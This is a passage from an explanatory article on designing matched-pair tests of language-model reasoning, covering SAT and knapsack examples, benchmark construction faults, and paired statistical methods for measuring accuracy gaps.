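On the 3-SAT pairs, GPT-5's pair score was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50. Only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished, and most of the others timed out. The 0.35 must exclude the unfinished runs, because counting them as wrong would have capped the score at about 0.2. If the finished runs cover about 14 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way, and 0.35 is not clearly better than coin-flipping. The finished runs may also have been the easier ones. The time-outs show only that GPT-5 could not finish in the time allowed, which is not evidence of recall.

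Zhang and colleagues also converted the pairs into vertex cover problems, where the task is to decide whether a given number of points in a network can touch every link. The conversion preserves the yes-or-no answer, yet GPT-5's pair score at 25 variables was only about 0.27. Either dependence on a familiar format or the length of the converted problems would explain the low score. In the textbook conversion, a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a network with 320 points and 565 links.

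Across all models, 75.3% of answers stayed the same after the conversion. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence that satisfiability tests predict performance on related problems, but a model that answered yes to everything would score 100% on this measure.

### Two literals per clause or three

The opening formulas have two literals per clause (2-SAT), so each clause can be read as an implication. For example, (not b or c) means "if b, then c". In the unsatisfiable formula, the clauses give the chain not b → a → b, so b cannot be false, and the chain b → c → not b, so b cannot be true. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable has both kinds of chain, which a program can check in time proportional to the formula's length. This method does not work for clauses with three literals. If a is false, (a or b or c) requires at least one of b and c to be true but does not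 determine which.

3-SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every formula in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. Such an algorithm would also give a polynomial-time method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Comparing 2-SAT with 3-SAT therefore shows how models respond when a small rule change removes the known quick method.

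Zhang and colleagues made 70 pairs of 2-SAT formulas at each of five sizes, up to 50 variables. GPT-5 kept a high pair score at every size, while Claude Opus 4 failed on almost all pairs with more than 10 variables. GPT-5's better results on 2-SAT than on 3-SAT fit the difference between the two problems, but 2-SAT formulas also tend to be much shorter. At the density where random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, a 50-variable formula has about 50 clauses (100 literals) in 2-SAT and about 213 clauses (640 literals) in 3-SAT.

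Formula length affects accuracy even within 2-SAT. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on unsatisfiable formulas built around two chains like those above, with harmless clauses added. The formulas are expressed in everyday sentences, for example about which team people are on. The quick method works on all of these formulas, but as they grew from 5 clauses to 100, the accuracy of Qwen3-Next fell from 100% to 76.7%, and that of one of Microsoft's Phi reasoning models fell from 83.3% to zero.

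The same study shows why a correct answer of "satisfiable" is weak evidence that a model has solved the formula. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got none of the 5-clause unsatisfiable formulas right. On one set of satisfiable formulas with 10 clauses, it gave the right verdict every time but a valid assignment only 1.7% of the time. The gap is smaller for stronger models. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right verdict on 67.2% of the combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026) and a fully correct answer on 51.7%. Asking for the assignment prevents models from getting credit for guessing "satisfiable", but they can still get credit for guessing "unsatisfiable".

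### Why an NP-complete problem can be easy

NP-completeness describes how the work of solving a problem grows with its size in the worst case, so the NP-complete member of a pair is not necessarily harder for any one small instance. For example, a program can try all 1,024 possible assignments of a 3-SAT formula with 10 variables in an instant. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) point out in *Hard Instances on Demand* that no single instance is hard in theory, because an algorithm could store its answer. The same is true of any finite test set, so a model can memorise answers to NP-complete problems as it can for any others.

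In practice, difficulty depends on the particular problem and the solver. Fravel and colleagues searched for the scheduling problems with ten jobs and five machines that took one solver the longest. The slowest they found took 238.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the slowest of 100,000 random problems. Size also predicted difficulty poorly. Some of their route-planning problems with 20 cities took several times longer than a classic problem with 229.

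Language models also do much worse on some small formulas than on others of the same type. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well at low and high densities, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the critical density. They did better on formulas with more solutions, as they would if they were guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did about equally well however many solutions a formula had, and it was nearly perfect on 2-SAT. Hazra and colleagues took this as a sign that R1 had learnt the underlying reasoning.

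### Two colours or three

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 12 families of problems, each with an NP-complete version and a matching polynomial-time version. In one family, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour.

With two colours, colouring one point forces the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, until the colouring is complete or two linked points clash. A clash occurs exactly when the network contains a loop with an odd number of points. In a ring of five points, for example, alternating red and blue fails at the last point. A third colour fixes the ring, but each neighbour then has two options instead of one, and the general problem becomes NP-complete.

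The rule about odd loops is a legitimate shortcut. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses it to show how sound knowledge can confound a test of reasoning, since a model that has learned the rule and detects such a loop can answer immediately.

To stop familiar wording from revealing the method, Sayeedi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem for up to ten rounds, or until four other models all failed it. Every rewrite had to pass several checks:

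- A reference program had to reproduce the answers to the worked examples.
- A model outside the panel of four had to solve the rewritten problem.
- The input format and numerical limits had to stay the same, and no algorithm could be named.
- Another model had to give the rewrite high marks for clarity and full marks for faithfulness.

Three students then compared 480 rewrites with the originals and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the rate is the same among the rewrites the students did not read, nearly 70 of the 2,114 problems are faulty.

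Twelve models each wrote one Python program per problem, and the program had to pass every test case. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved in five of the 12 families and in all 12.

| Family | Polynomial-time twin | NP-complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring points with two or three colours | 74.7 | 40.0 |
| 2-SAT or 3-SAT | 70.8 | 45.5 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 73.6 | 28.6 |
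| Matching in pairs or triples | 69.6 | 64.4 |
| Colouring links instead of points | 26.7 | 24.2 |
| All 12 families | 63.8 | 35.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best averages, 94.4% on the twins and 68.4% on the NP-complete versions. Colouring links was hard in both versions because even the polynomial-time method is difficult to write.

These gaps do not show that the models missed the change from two colours to three. Some of the three-colour tests are networks of up to about 1,200 points with a hidden solution that no practical search would find, so even a model that recognised the problem and wrote a sound search would fail them. In another family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a correct search that ran out of time. Many other failures had little to do with complexity. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failures on NP-complete test cases, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed code.

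Increasing the time limit from 1 to 10 seconds raised accuracy on the NP-complete versions only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most failing programs are wrong, not just slow. Only 22.7% of failures were time-outs, which supports this conclusion. The small gain from extra time is weaker evidence, because a search whose work doubles with each added variable can handle only about three more variables in ten times the time.

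A program that applied an easier problem's method to the hard one would be better evidence of a memorised heuristic. Llama-4-Scout did something like this on a rail-freight problem that required whole-number flows. Its program tried to solve the version that allows fractions, for which fast methods exist. The study's failure categories do not count such cases, but researchers could count them by storing the easier method's answer.

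The rewriting gives more direct evidence about memorisation. With the original wording, the models solved 86.0% of the twins and 61.4% of the NP-complete versions. After the final rewrite they solved 56.4% and 41.9%, so the gap shrank from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that familiar phrasing accounted for part of the original gap. But the two scores fell by similar proportions, 34% for the twins and 32% for the NP-complete versions. The rewriting was also designed to make models fail, and the problems averaged 378 words, so the new text may simply have been harder to follow.

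### Textbook problems in costume and in reverse

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, controlled difficulty more tightly by presenting the same problems in different ways. They used three optimisation problems that are at least as hard as NP-complete ones: colouring a network with the fewest colours, filling a knapsack with the most valuable items, and finding the shortest round trip. For each problem, they presented 150 random examples in textbook form and in three "costumes", which are surface-only variants. One costume turns colouring into planning parties so that no guest meets an ex.

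Duchnowski and colleagues also reversed the rules and adjusted the numbers to match. Suppose a knapsack holds 5 kg, and items weighing 2, 3 and 4 kg are worth 3, 4 and 6. The best choice is the 2 kg and 3 kg items, worth 7. In the inverted problem, the goal is to find the least valuable selection that weighs at least 4 kg, the total weight of 9 kg minus the 5 kg capacity. The answer is the 4 kg item, the one item the original solution left out. For round trips, they subtracted every distance from a constant and asked for the longest trip, which is the same route as before. For colouring, they swapped linked and unlinked pairs and required different colours for points without a link.

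The table shows the percentage of problems solved optimally. GPT-4o was prompted to think step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length by default.

| Problem | Model | Textbook | Costumes | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | GPT-4o | 60.7 | 54.2 | 1.3 |
| Colouring | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| Knapsack | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |
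| Round trip | GPT-4o | 31.3 | 29.6 | 17.3 |
| Round trip | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |

Costumes had little effect on GPT-4o here. They lowered its accuracy much more when it only had to translate the problem into code for an exact solver, with accuracy on round-trip problems falling from 86.0% to 48.9%. The solver did all the searching, so the drop came from turning the story into code.

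Inversion ruined the results on colouring but not on the knapsack problem. Both have well-known textbook forms, so reliance on memorised rules should have hurt both. However, inverted colouring takes an extra step, even though its solution is the same as the original's. The problem lists the links, but the rule applies to pairs without one, so the solver first has to work out which links are missing.

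Duchnowski and colleagues also checked how often GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the textbook rules. With a worked example in the prompt, 10% would have been. This understates how often GPT-4o followed those rules, because it solved only about half of the textbook problems with that prompt. Roughly a fifth of the errors may therefore have come from following the textbook rules. DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed because it reached the length limit before settling on an answer, as it did in 93 of the 100 unsuccessful attempts that the researchers read.

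Many of the random examples were easy despite the problems' reputation. A greedy rule that colours the best-connected points first found an optimal colouring 98% of the time. For the knapsack, taking items in order of value per kilogram was optimal 75.3% of the time. When Duchnowski and colleagues used only knapsack problems on which this rule fails, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 18.0%, which they interpret as evidence that models mainly follow greedy strategies. Problems that defeat a greedy rule may also be harder for other methods, but a matched pair can keep the size and the amount of searching the same:

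- Base item: a knapsack holds 10 kg, and the items weigh 5, 5 and 5 kg and are worth 12, 9 and 8.
- Changed item: a knapsack holds 10 kg, and the items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kg and are worth 12, 9 and 8.

In the base problem, the greedy rule takes the items worth 12 and 9, and their total of 21 is optimal. In the changed problem, it takes the item worth 12, which leaves no room for another, but the optimal choice is the other two items, worth 17 together. A model that answers 12 has probably followed the greedy rule.

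## Checking that a pair differs only where it should

The two knapsack problems above differ in one digit, but matched problems often also differ in important ways that their builders did not intend. For example, SenseMath's controls had shortcuts of their own, and GSM-Symbolic's templates used larger numbers than the questions they came from. Either fault can make a model look as if it had missed a hidden structure, so builders have to check the items before testing any model on them.

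### A correct answer, and only one

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred mostly unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar.

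Errors in an answer key can leave the ranking of models unchanged, because every model loses points on the same problems. But they distort the gap between two kinds of problem whenever one kind has more errors than the other. This is often a risk with matched pairs, because the base item may come from a published collection that thousands of people have used, while the changed item is new. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the changed items and none of the base items, a perfect solver will appear to lose 10 points when the structure changes.

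*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors occur when software rewrites problems. Across three published rewriting methods, the new reference answers were correct for 87–95% of the GSM8K variants and 80–87% of the MATH variants. A perfect solver would therefore lose 13 to 20 points on the MATH variants, about as much as o1-mini lost on the hard problems in MATH-Perturb, where people had checked the answers.

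Zhou and colleagues' own method uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. One language model rewrites the problem without solving it, a second translates the result into Lean, and a third searches for a proof of the answer. The researchers keep the rewritten problem only if Lean accepts the proof. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the English one, so a language model judges this three times and must approve it each time. Human auditors read 600 of the problems that passed and found no errors.

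This method loses many of the harder problems. It kept 92% of the problems from the easiest level of MATH, 34% from the hardest, and none of 30 from AIME 2025, a school competition. Anyone who filters changed items this way should also drop the base item of each rejected item, or the remaining base items will be harder on average than the changed ones.

Verifying the key also requires showing that no other answer is right. One of the rewritten problems asks for every real x at which g(x) = 5x − 12 equals its own inverse, (x + 12)/5. Substituting x = 3 gives 3 on both sides, so 3 is a solution, but this does not rule out others. The Lean proof establishes that 3 is the only solution, which random evaluation cannot do, although it is useful for confirming identities.

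### Changing one factor at a time

Two correct items may still differ in how much work they take. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists nine factors that can make an algebra problem harder. The paper's program varies one factor and sets the other eight as low as possible.

| Factor | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 to 751 symbols | 3 + 2 + 6 |
| Nesting | 1 to 8 levels | 3 + 7 × (6 + 5 × (2 + …)) |
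| Type of operation | 12 types, from a minus sign to powers | 2⁷ |
| Parallel sub-results | 2 to 200 products | 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 |
| Operations inside each of two branches | 0 to 30 | 2 × (9 + 9 × (2 + …)) |
| Number of ways to solve the problem | 8 problem types | (8² − 2²)/(8 + 2) |
| Repeated terms to count | 5 to 300 | 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 |
| Steps that depend on the previous one | 1 to 12 | (3 + 4) × 2 − 5 |
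| Digits in each number | 1 to 15 | 4,929 × 1,774 |

SymPy computes every answer before any model is given the problem. If SymPy fails or takes longer than 12 seconds, the program discards the problem and generates another. The builder can make the problems harder as models improve by changing one number in the program.

A model could fail on a long sum of identical terms because it miscounts the terms or because it gets the arithmetic wrong. Patil and colleagues therefore pair each sum with a control that reaches the same result through a power, so the model has no terms to count. If a model solves the control but fails the sum, they conclude that counting is the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved every sum of up to 300 terms, probably by turning it into a multiplication, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms onwards.

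However, the control is much shorter than the sum, so it removes the long input as well as the need to count. A closer control would print the same 60 sevens and state that there are 60 of them.

Patil and colleagues' main finding is that models fail when a problem has too many parallel sub-results. Each problem adds up several products of single digits, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 7. All seven models, none newer than 2025, were right every time with up to 12 products. Accuracy fell sharply between 20 and 30 products, reaching zero for every model at 30. Qwen3 235B failed at the same point as Llama 3 8B, although it is about 30 times larger. They conclude that the way these models are built limits how many intermediate results they can hold at once, and that greater size does not help.

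The experiment does not completely isolate that factor, because a sum of 30 products is longer than a sum of 12. A sum of K products contains 2K numbers, K multiplication signs and K − 1 plus signs, for a total of 4K − 1 symbols, which is 47 for 12 products and 119 for 30. In the separate length test, which uses plain sums of single digits, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had fallen to zero by 201 symbols, so length may account for part of their collapse. Length explains less for Qwen3 235B, which still solved more than 40% of the plain sums at 201 symbols.

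A better test would compare the sum of 30 products with a sum of 60 single digits. Both have 119 symbols and 59 operations, but only the first has products to work out. Even a clear difference in performance would not prove that memory is the limit, because a model that writes out its steps can add each product to a running total and never has to hold 30 results at once.

The sample sizes are also uncertain. Patil and colleagues describe 50 problems at each level, but some of their reported scores, such as 17% and 67%, are impossible with 50 problems. Their marking accepts any answer within 0.5% of the correct one, so a model could answer 603 when the correct total is 600 and still pass.

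Builders can measure the factors they can't hold fixed. Zhou and colleagues compared 13 models' performance losses on rewritten MATH problems with several properties of the rewriting. Changes in length, wording and number size barely correlated with the losses (between −0.03 and 0.01). The length of the new solution correlated weakly (0.17), which suggests that some variants were harder because they took more steps. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve difficulty, so these figures don't establish that larger changes in length and number size are harmless.

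A pair's answers also need checking for differences in form. If only one member's answer contains a root, exact text matching like RV-Bench's can penalise that member alone.

### Wording with one meaning

Rewording a problem can change its answer without anyone noticing. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, took true theorems from Lean's library, had GPT-4o reword them, and asked nine models whether each version was true. The models did worst on rewordings that changed connecting words, such as "if" or "exactly when", and four of the models failed 22.2% of these rewordings on average.

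People checked 15 such rewordings and found that 7 had changed the meaning. For example, GPT-4o reworded the theorem that a number which divides both m and n also divides m + n. In its version, a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each" part, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that answered "false" were right, but the answer key marked them wrong. Without the seven faulty items, the failure rate fell to about 11%.

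Leaving out a condition can cause the same problem. Another rewording said that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. This holds for real numbers but not for all complex ones, because |i|² is 1 and i² is −1. The original theorem included a condition that limited it to cases where the statement is true.

Thomas and Thomas found that a machine-written rewording in MathCheck, an older test, had changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which a careful reader may take to mean five times. The models they tested still gave the expected answer, so the fault was not visible in their scores.

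Ambiguity in a base item distorts the gap in the other direction. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a study of reworded school problems, found that some variants raised scores because the original was unclear. One original did not state whether a month meant four weeks or 30 days, but its variant did. When a model fails such a base item and solves the variant, the difference is not evidence about whether it follows the problem's structure.

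Thomas and Thomas also propose a low-effort way to find bad rewordings: flag any item where most models solve the original but fail the new version. On MathCheck this flagged 4 of 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth out of four. After the removal, GPT-4o was only one or two groups out of 125 behind the models in second and third place, so the change in rank reflects a very small difference.

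An automatic filter of this kind would delete the matched items that reveal a shared heuristic, because if several models rely on the same one, they will all solve the base item and fail the changed one. A builder can use the flag to decide which items to reread, but should remove items only on mathematical grounds.

### Cases small enough to solve by trial

Some versions of a problem are so small that solving them doesn't require the hidden structure. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collected 121 competition problems that ask for an object with certain properties, and varied the numbers to make 455 versions. One problem asks for an n × n matrix (a table of numbers) with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose multiples can be added together to make every row of the matrix.

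With n = 10, solving the problem takes some insight. One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j, which is zero on the diagonal and positive elsewhere. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every row is a combination of the same three rows, so the rank can't exceed 3. With n = 2 or n = 3, any positive numbers off the diagonal will do, because a matrix with at most three rows can't have rank above 3. Balunović and colleagues draw n from 6 to 15.

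One test of the effect of size used ten problems, with 24 versions of each, including sizes that would normally be excluded. Google's Flash-Thinking model solved nearly all the trivial versions and did worse as the solutions grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions to search by brute force succeeded only on very small versions. If a base item were small and its changed item large, the gap in accuracy between them would reflect size. If both were trivial, there might be no gap.

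Balunović and colleagues also ran brute-force programs on their problems and revised those that such a program could solve trivially. On the final collection, brute force solved fewer than 10% of versions. They had a second person review every problem and tested whether a language model could solve it when given the solution. Because many different objects can be correct, each problem has a program that tests the properties of the object the model submits. The researchers still had to drop five problems later and correct the programs for five others.

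The opening equations have a mild form of this weakness. Someone who tries x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the base item will find the answer without any algebra. Trial and error is much less likely to find a solution such as −3/2.

### Cues from labels and writing style

A solver can also score well by favouring common answers. All of the theorems in Thomas and Thomas's main test are true, so a model that always answers "true" would score 100%. They wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by making one small edit, such as dropping a condition, and found a counterexample to each false version. When true and false statements count equally, always answering "true" scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3%, so neither relied on always answering "true".

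Even when each answer is correct equally often, a model can guess the right one if some visible feature is correlated with it. For example, the changed digit may always be in the second bracket, or the base item may always come first in the file. Shuffling the order, varying the position of the edit and asking each question in a separate conversation prevent the model from using such cues.

Writing style is harder to balance, particularly when a language model writes the pairs. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) measured how much style can matter in retrieval, rather than problem solving. In the test they examined, MathNet-Retrieve, a retrieval model receives a problem and has to find, among 117,088 documents, the one that states the same problem in another form. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote each correct document and three near-misses that change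 the problem.

Two copies of a small retrieval model were each trained on 6,145 rows of examples made from the same source problems. For one copy, Qwen3-32B wrote the examples using the test's published prompt. For the other, a program edited formulas without using a language model. SymPy proved that each correct rewrite was equivalent to the original, and a numerical counterexample confirmed that each near-miss was not. On the easiest part of the test, the copy trained on Qwen's examples put the correct document first for 62.4% of problems, compared with 17.1% for the other copy.

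That lead mostly disappeared on duplicates that no model had written. On olympiad problems that appear in several countries' booklets in different languages, it shrank to about 10 points, and both copies did worse than the model had before this training. On problems reprinted in the same language, the copy trained on Qwen's examples scored 5 points lower than the other, which is within the margin of error.

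Much of the 45-point lead did not depend on the test's exact prompt. Habibullah and colleagues recovered 30 and 22 of the points by using rewrites that Qwen had produced under two unrelated prompts, along with the SymPy near-misses. Paraphrases made by translating the problems into another language and back recovered fewer than 2. The retrieval model therefore seems to have learnt what machine rewrites look like, although part of the difference may be because translation changes a text less deeply.

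The 45 points do not apply to a model that has to solve problems, because writing style does not reveal that an answer is 17. The risk is greater when there are only two possible answers, such as "solvable" and "no solution", and a language model wrote most of the items with one of them. A model trained on similar items could then learn to associate the style with that answer. Using different companies' models to write the test and the training examples would not remove the risk, since Gemini wrote the retrieval test and Qwen wrote the training examples that let a model exploit it.

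Two precautions do carry over. The same writer, human or machine, should produce both the base items and the changed ones, preferably from one template. The builder can then train a simple program to guess the answer from the wording alone, and check that it does no better than chance on pairs it has not seen. Habibullah and colleagues built such a program for the retrieval test, and it partly separated the correct documents from the near-misses, scoring 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also advise keeping a set of items that no model wrote and comparing scores on it with scores on the model-written items.

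### The checks applied to one pair

The knapsack pair passes only some of these checks. Both problems have a 10 kg limit and three items worth 12, 9 and 8. Each item weighs 5 kg in the original problem, but the item worth 12 weighs 6 kg in the changed one.

| Check | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and unique answers | Listing all eight selections confirms 21 and 17, with no ties | None |
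| Length, number size and answer form | One digit differs, and both answers have two digits | None |
| Amount of work | Three pairs of items fit in the base item and one in the changed item, so the changed item is slightly easier | None, as this cannot explain a failure on the changed item |
| One meaning | The changed answer becomes 19.2 if the solver may split items, and 18 if it may take the same item twice | State that each item is available once and only whole |
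| No solution by trial | A solver can list eight selections in a few lines | Use 12 items, which allow 4,096 selections |
| No visible cue | A 6 kg item always means that the greedy rule fails | Add problems in which the 6 kg item is worth 18 and is the best choice, and shuffle the items |
| No cue from style | Both problems use the same sentences | None |

The repairs can introduce new faults. With 12 items, two selections may tie for the best total, or the greedy rule may happen to find the best selection. A program therefore has to search all 4,096 selections and rerun the other checks.

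## Scoring matched sets and separating memory from difficulty

Even sound items give noisy results, so researchers have to establish that a gap is real before they explain it. Suppose a model answers both members of 200 pairs once, with these invented results:

| | Changed item right | Changed item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base item right | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Base item wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
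| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Accuracy is 180/200, or 90%, on the base items and 160/200, or 80%, on the changed items. The pair score is 150/200, or 75%, and with those two accuracies it could only be between 70% and 80%.

The pair score does not show which member of a pair the model tends to get wrong. If the 40 mixed pairs had split evenly, the pair score would still be 75%, but accuracy would be 85% on both kinds of item and there would be no gap. Publishing all four counts lets readers work out every other figure.

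### Testing the gap

McNemar's test uses only the mixed pairs, because a pair with two right or two wrong answers says nothing about which member is harder. If the change in structure made no difference, each mixed pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs where only the base item is right and c where only the changed item is, b would average (b + c)/2 with a variance of (b + c)/4. Squaring the distance from that average and dividing by the variance gives

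(b − c)²/(b + c) = (30 − 10)²/40 = 10.

A value of 10 or more would occur by chance with a probability (p) of about 0.002.

The version of the test matters more when there are few mixed pairs. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and also gives 0.002 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. Its false alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, when up to 5% is allowed. They recommend either the formula above or a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p. In one of their medical examples, the mixed pairs split 16 to 6. The exact test gives 0.053 and the mid-p version 0.035, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold.

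The gap also needs a margin of error. Each pair scores +1 if only the base item is right, −1 if only the changed item is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 20/200, or 0.10, which is the 10-point gap. The variance is 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19, so the standard error is √(0.19/200), or 3.1 points. Treating the two halves as unrelated tests would give √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/200), or 3.5 points. The 95% interval is 4 to 16 points with pairing and 3 to 17 without.

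Pairing makes the test more precise when the two versions in a pair tend to be easy or hard together. Even with a correlation of only 0.25 here, an unpaired test would need about 263 items of each kind to be as precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on the same questions.

### Asking more than once

A model's answer to a single item can change from one run to the next. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs each flawed problem with a valid twin. On one group of 18 flawed problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. A list of the pairs that a model "fails" can therefore be unreliable even when the average is stable.

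Researchers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Further repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

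In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that the kind from varying answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming tasks, an unpaired comparison could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Combining pairing with averaging lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is a poor substitute. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, this turns any chance of a correct answer above 50% into certain success and any chance below 50% into certain failure. A model with a 55% chance of answering the original item correctly and a 45% chance on the changed item would then appear to be completely unable to handle the changed item.

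### Pairs from the same template

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if a program made them from a few templates. If the 200 invented pairs came from 20 templates, ten from each, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores (+1, 0 or −1) of two pairs from the same template. At ρ = 0.3 it would be 5.9 points instead of 3.1, and the interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 22, so the gap could be zero. If all ten pairs from a template gave the same result, the 200 pairs would carry no more information than 20 independent ones.

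The correction can be large. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore treats a set of rewritten GSM8K problems as a sample of 100 templates, however many problems those templates generate. It concludes that a set of this size can rule out a large effect of recognising the original problems but not a small one.

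A mixed model, such as the one Długosz and colleagues used to re-analyse GSM-Symbolic, handles this with the following equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u.

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their logarithm. "Variant" is 1 for a rewritten question and 0 for an original, u is the template's easiness, and β₁ is the effect of rewriting. For matched pairs, "changed" would replace "variant", and each pair could also have its own u.

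This equation assumes that the change has the same effect on the log-odds in every template. If some templates become much harder and others don't, the result will look more certain than it is. Długosz and colleagues guarded against such problems by drawing whole templates at random, with repeats, and refitting the equation 2,000 times. A single fit had found significant effects for two more models than this procedure did.

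An effect can also look larger within pairs than across the whole test. In the invented data, the odds of success are 9 to 1 on base items and 4 to 1 on changed items, so the odds ratio for the whole test is 2.25. The estimated odds ratio within a single pair is 30/10, or 3. Both are correct, but the ratio for the whole test is closer to 1 because it averages over easy and hard pairs.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates paired and clustered comparisons. A simple way to test the whole procedure is to run a matched set's base items twice and check that the measured gap is close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model.

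### Gaps created by selection

Some studies include only pairs whose base item the model solved, since a model that fails the base item may not know the method at all. In the invented data, this leaves 180 pairs. Accuracy is 100% on their base items by construction and 150/180, or 83%, on their changed items. The selection removes the ten pairs in which the model failed the base item but solved the changed one, and the gap grows from 10 points to 17.

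Keeping only the base items that the model solved can even create a gap where none exists. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving any item, whatever its structure. It will solve about 180 of the 200 base items and about 162 of the changed partners of those 180, so accuracy will seem to fall from 100% to 90%. Running the selected base items again would reveal the error, because the model would solve only about 162 of them too.

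A second run helps correct for luck in a single run, but a model may still solve a base item reliably because its numbers are convenient, and the changed item may not share that advantage. Comparing the changed item with a fresh surface-only variant of the base item deals with both problems.

Searching for failures has the opposite bias. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests MASTER, a program that keeps rewriting a problem in search of a version that a model fails. A model that answers a problem correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, even if nobody rewrites the problem. The researchers therefore also gave the models each unchanged problem as many times as MASTER had tried. Repetition raised the failure rate, but rewriting raised it further, and the models kept failing many of the difficult versions on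 repeated attempts.

Testing many models also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 tests at the 5% level. Holm's correction, which Długosz and colleagues used, compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on. The invented result would still be significant as one of 20 tests, since its p-value of 0.0016 is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

### Scores near 100%

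A strong model may show only a small gap, which takes more pairs to detect. Suppose a model solves 99% of base items and 97% of changed ones. It solves only the base item in 2.5% of pairs and only the changed item in 0.5%. A study would need roughly 600 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point gap, compared with about 150 for the 10-point gap.

A ceiling on scores can also make two effects seem to depend on each other. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews experiments in which people often miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. A harder first target seemed to change the size of this effect only in experiments where scores converged near 100%. Using harder items avoids this problem, as does measuring effort, for example through response times. In *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance*,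 adults answered 92% of word problems correctly, a possible ceiling according to the study, but they still took about 1.2 seconds longer when a problem required carrying or borrowing.

### Crossing structure with familiarity

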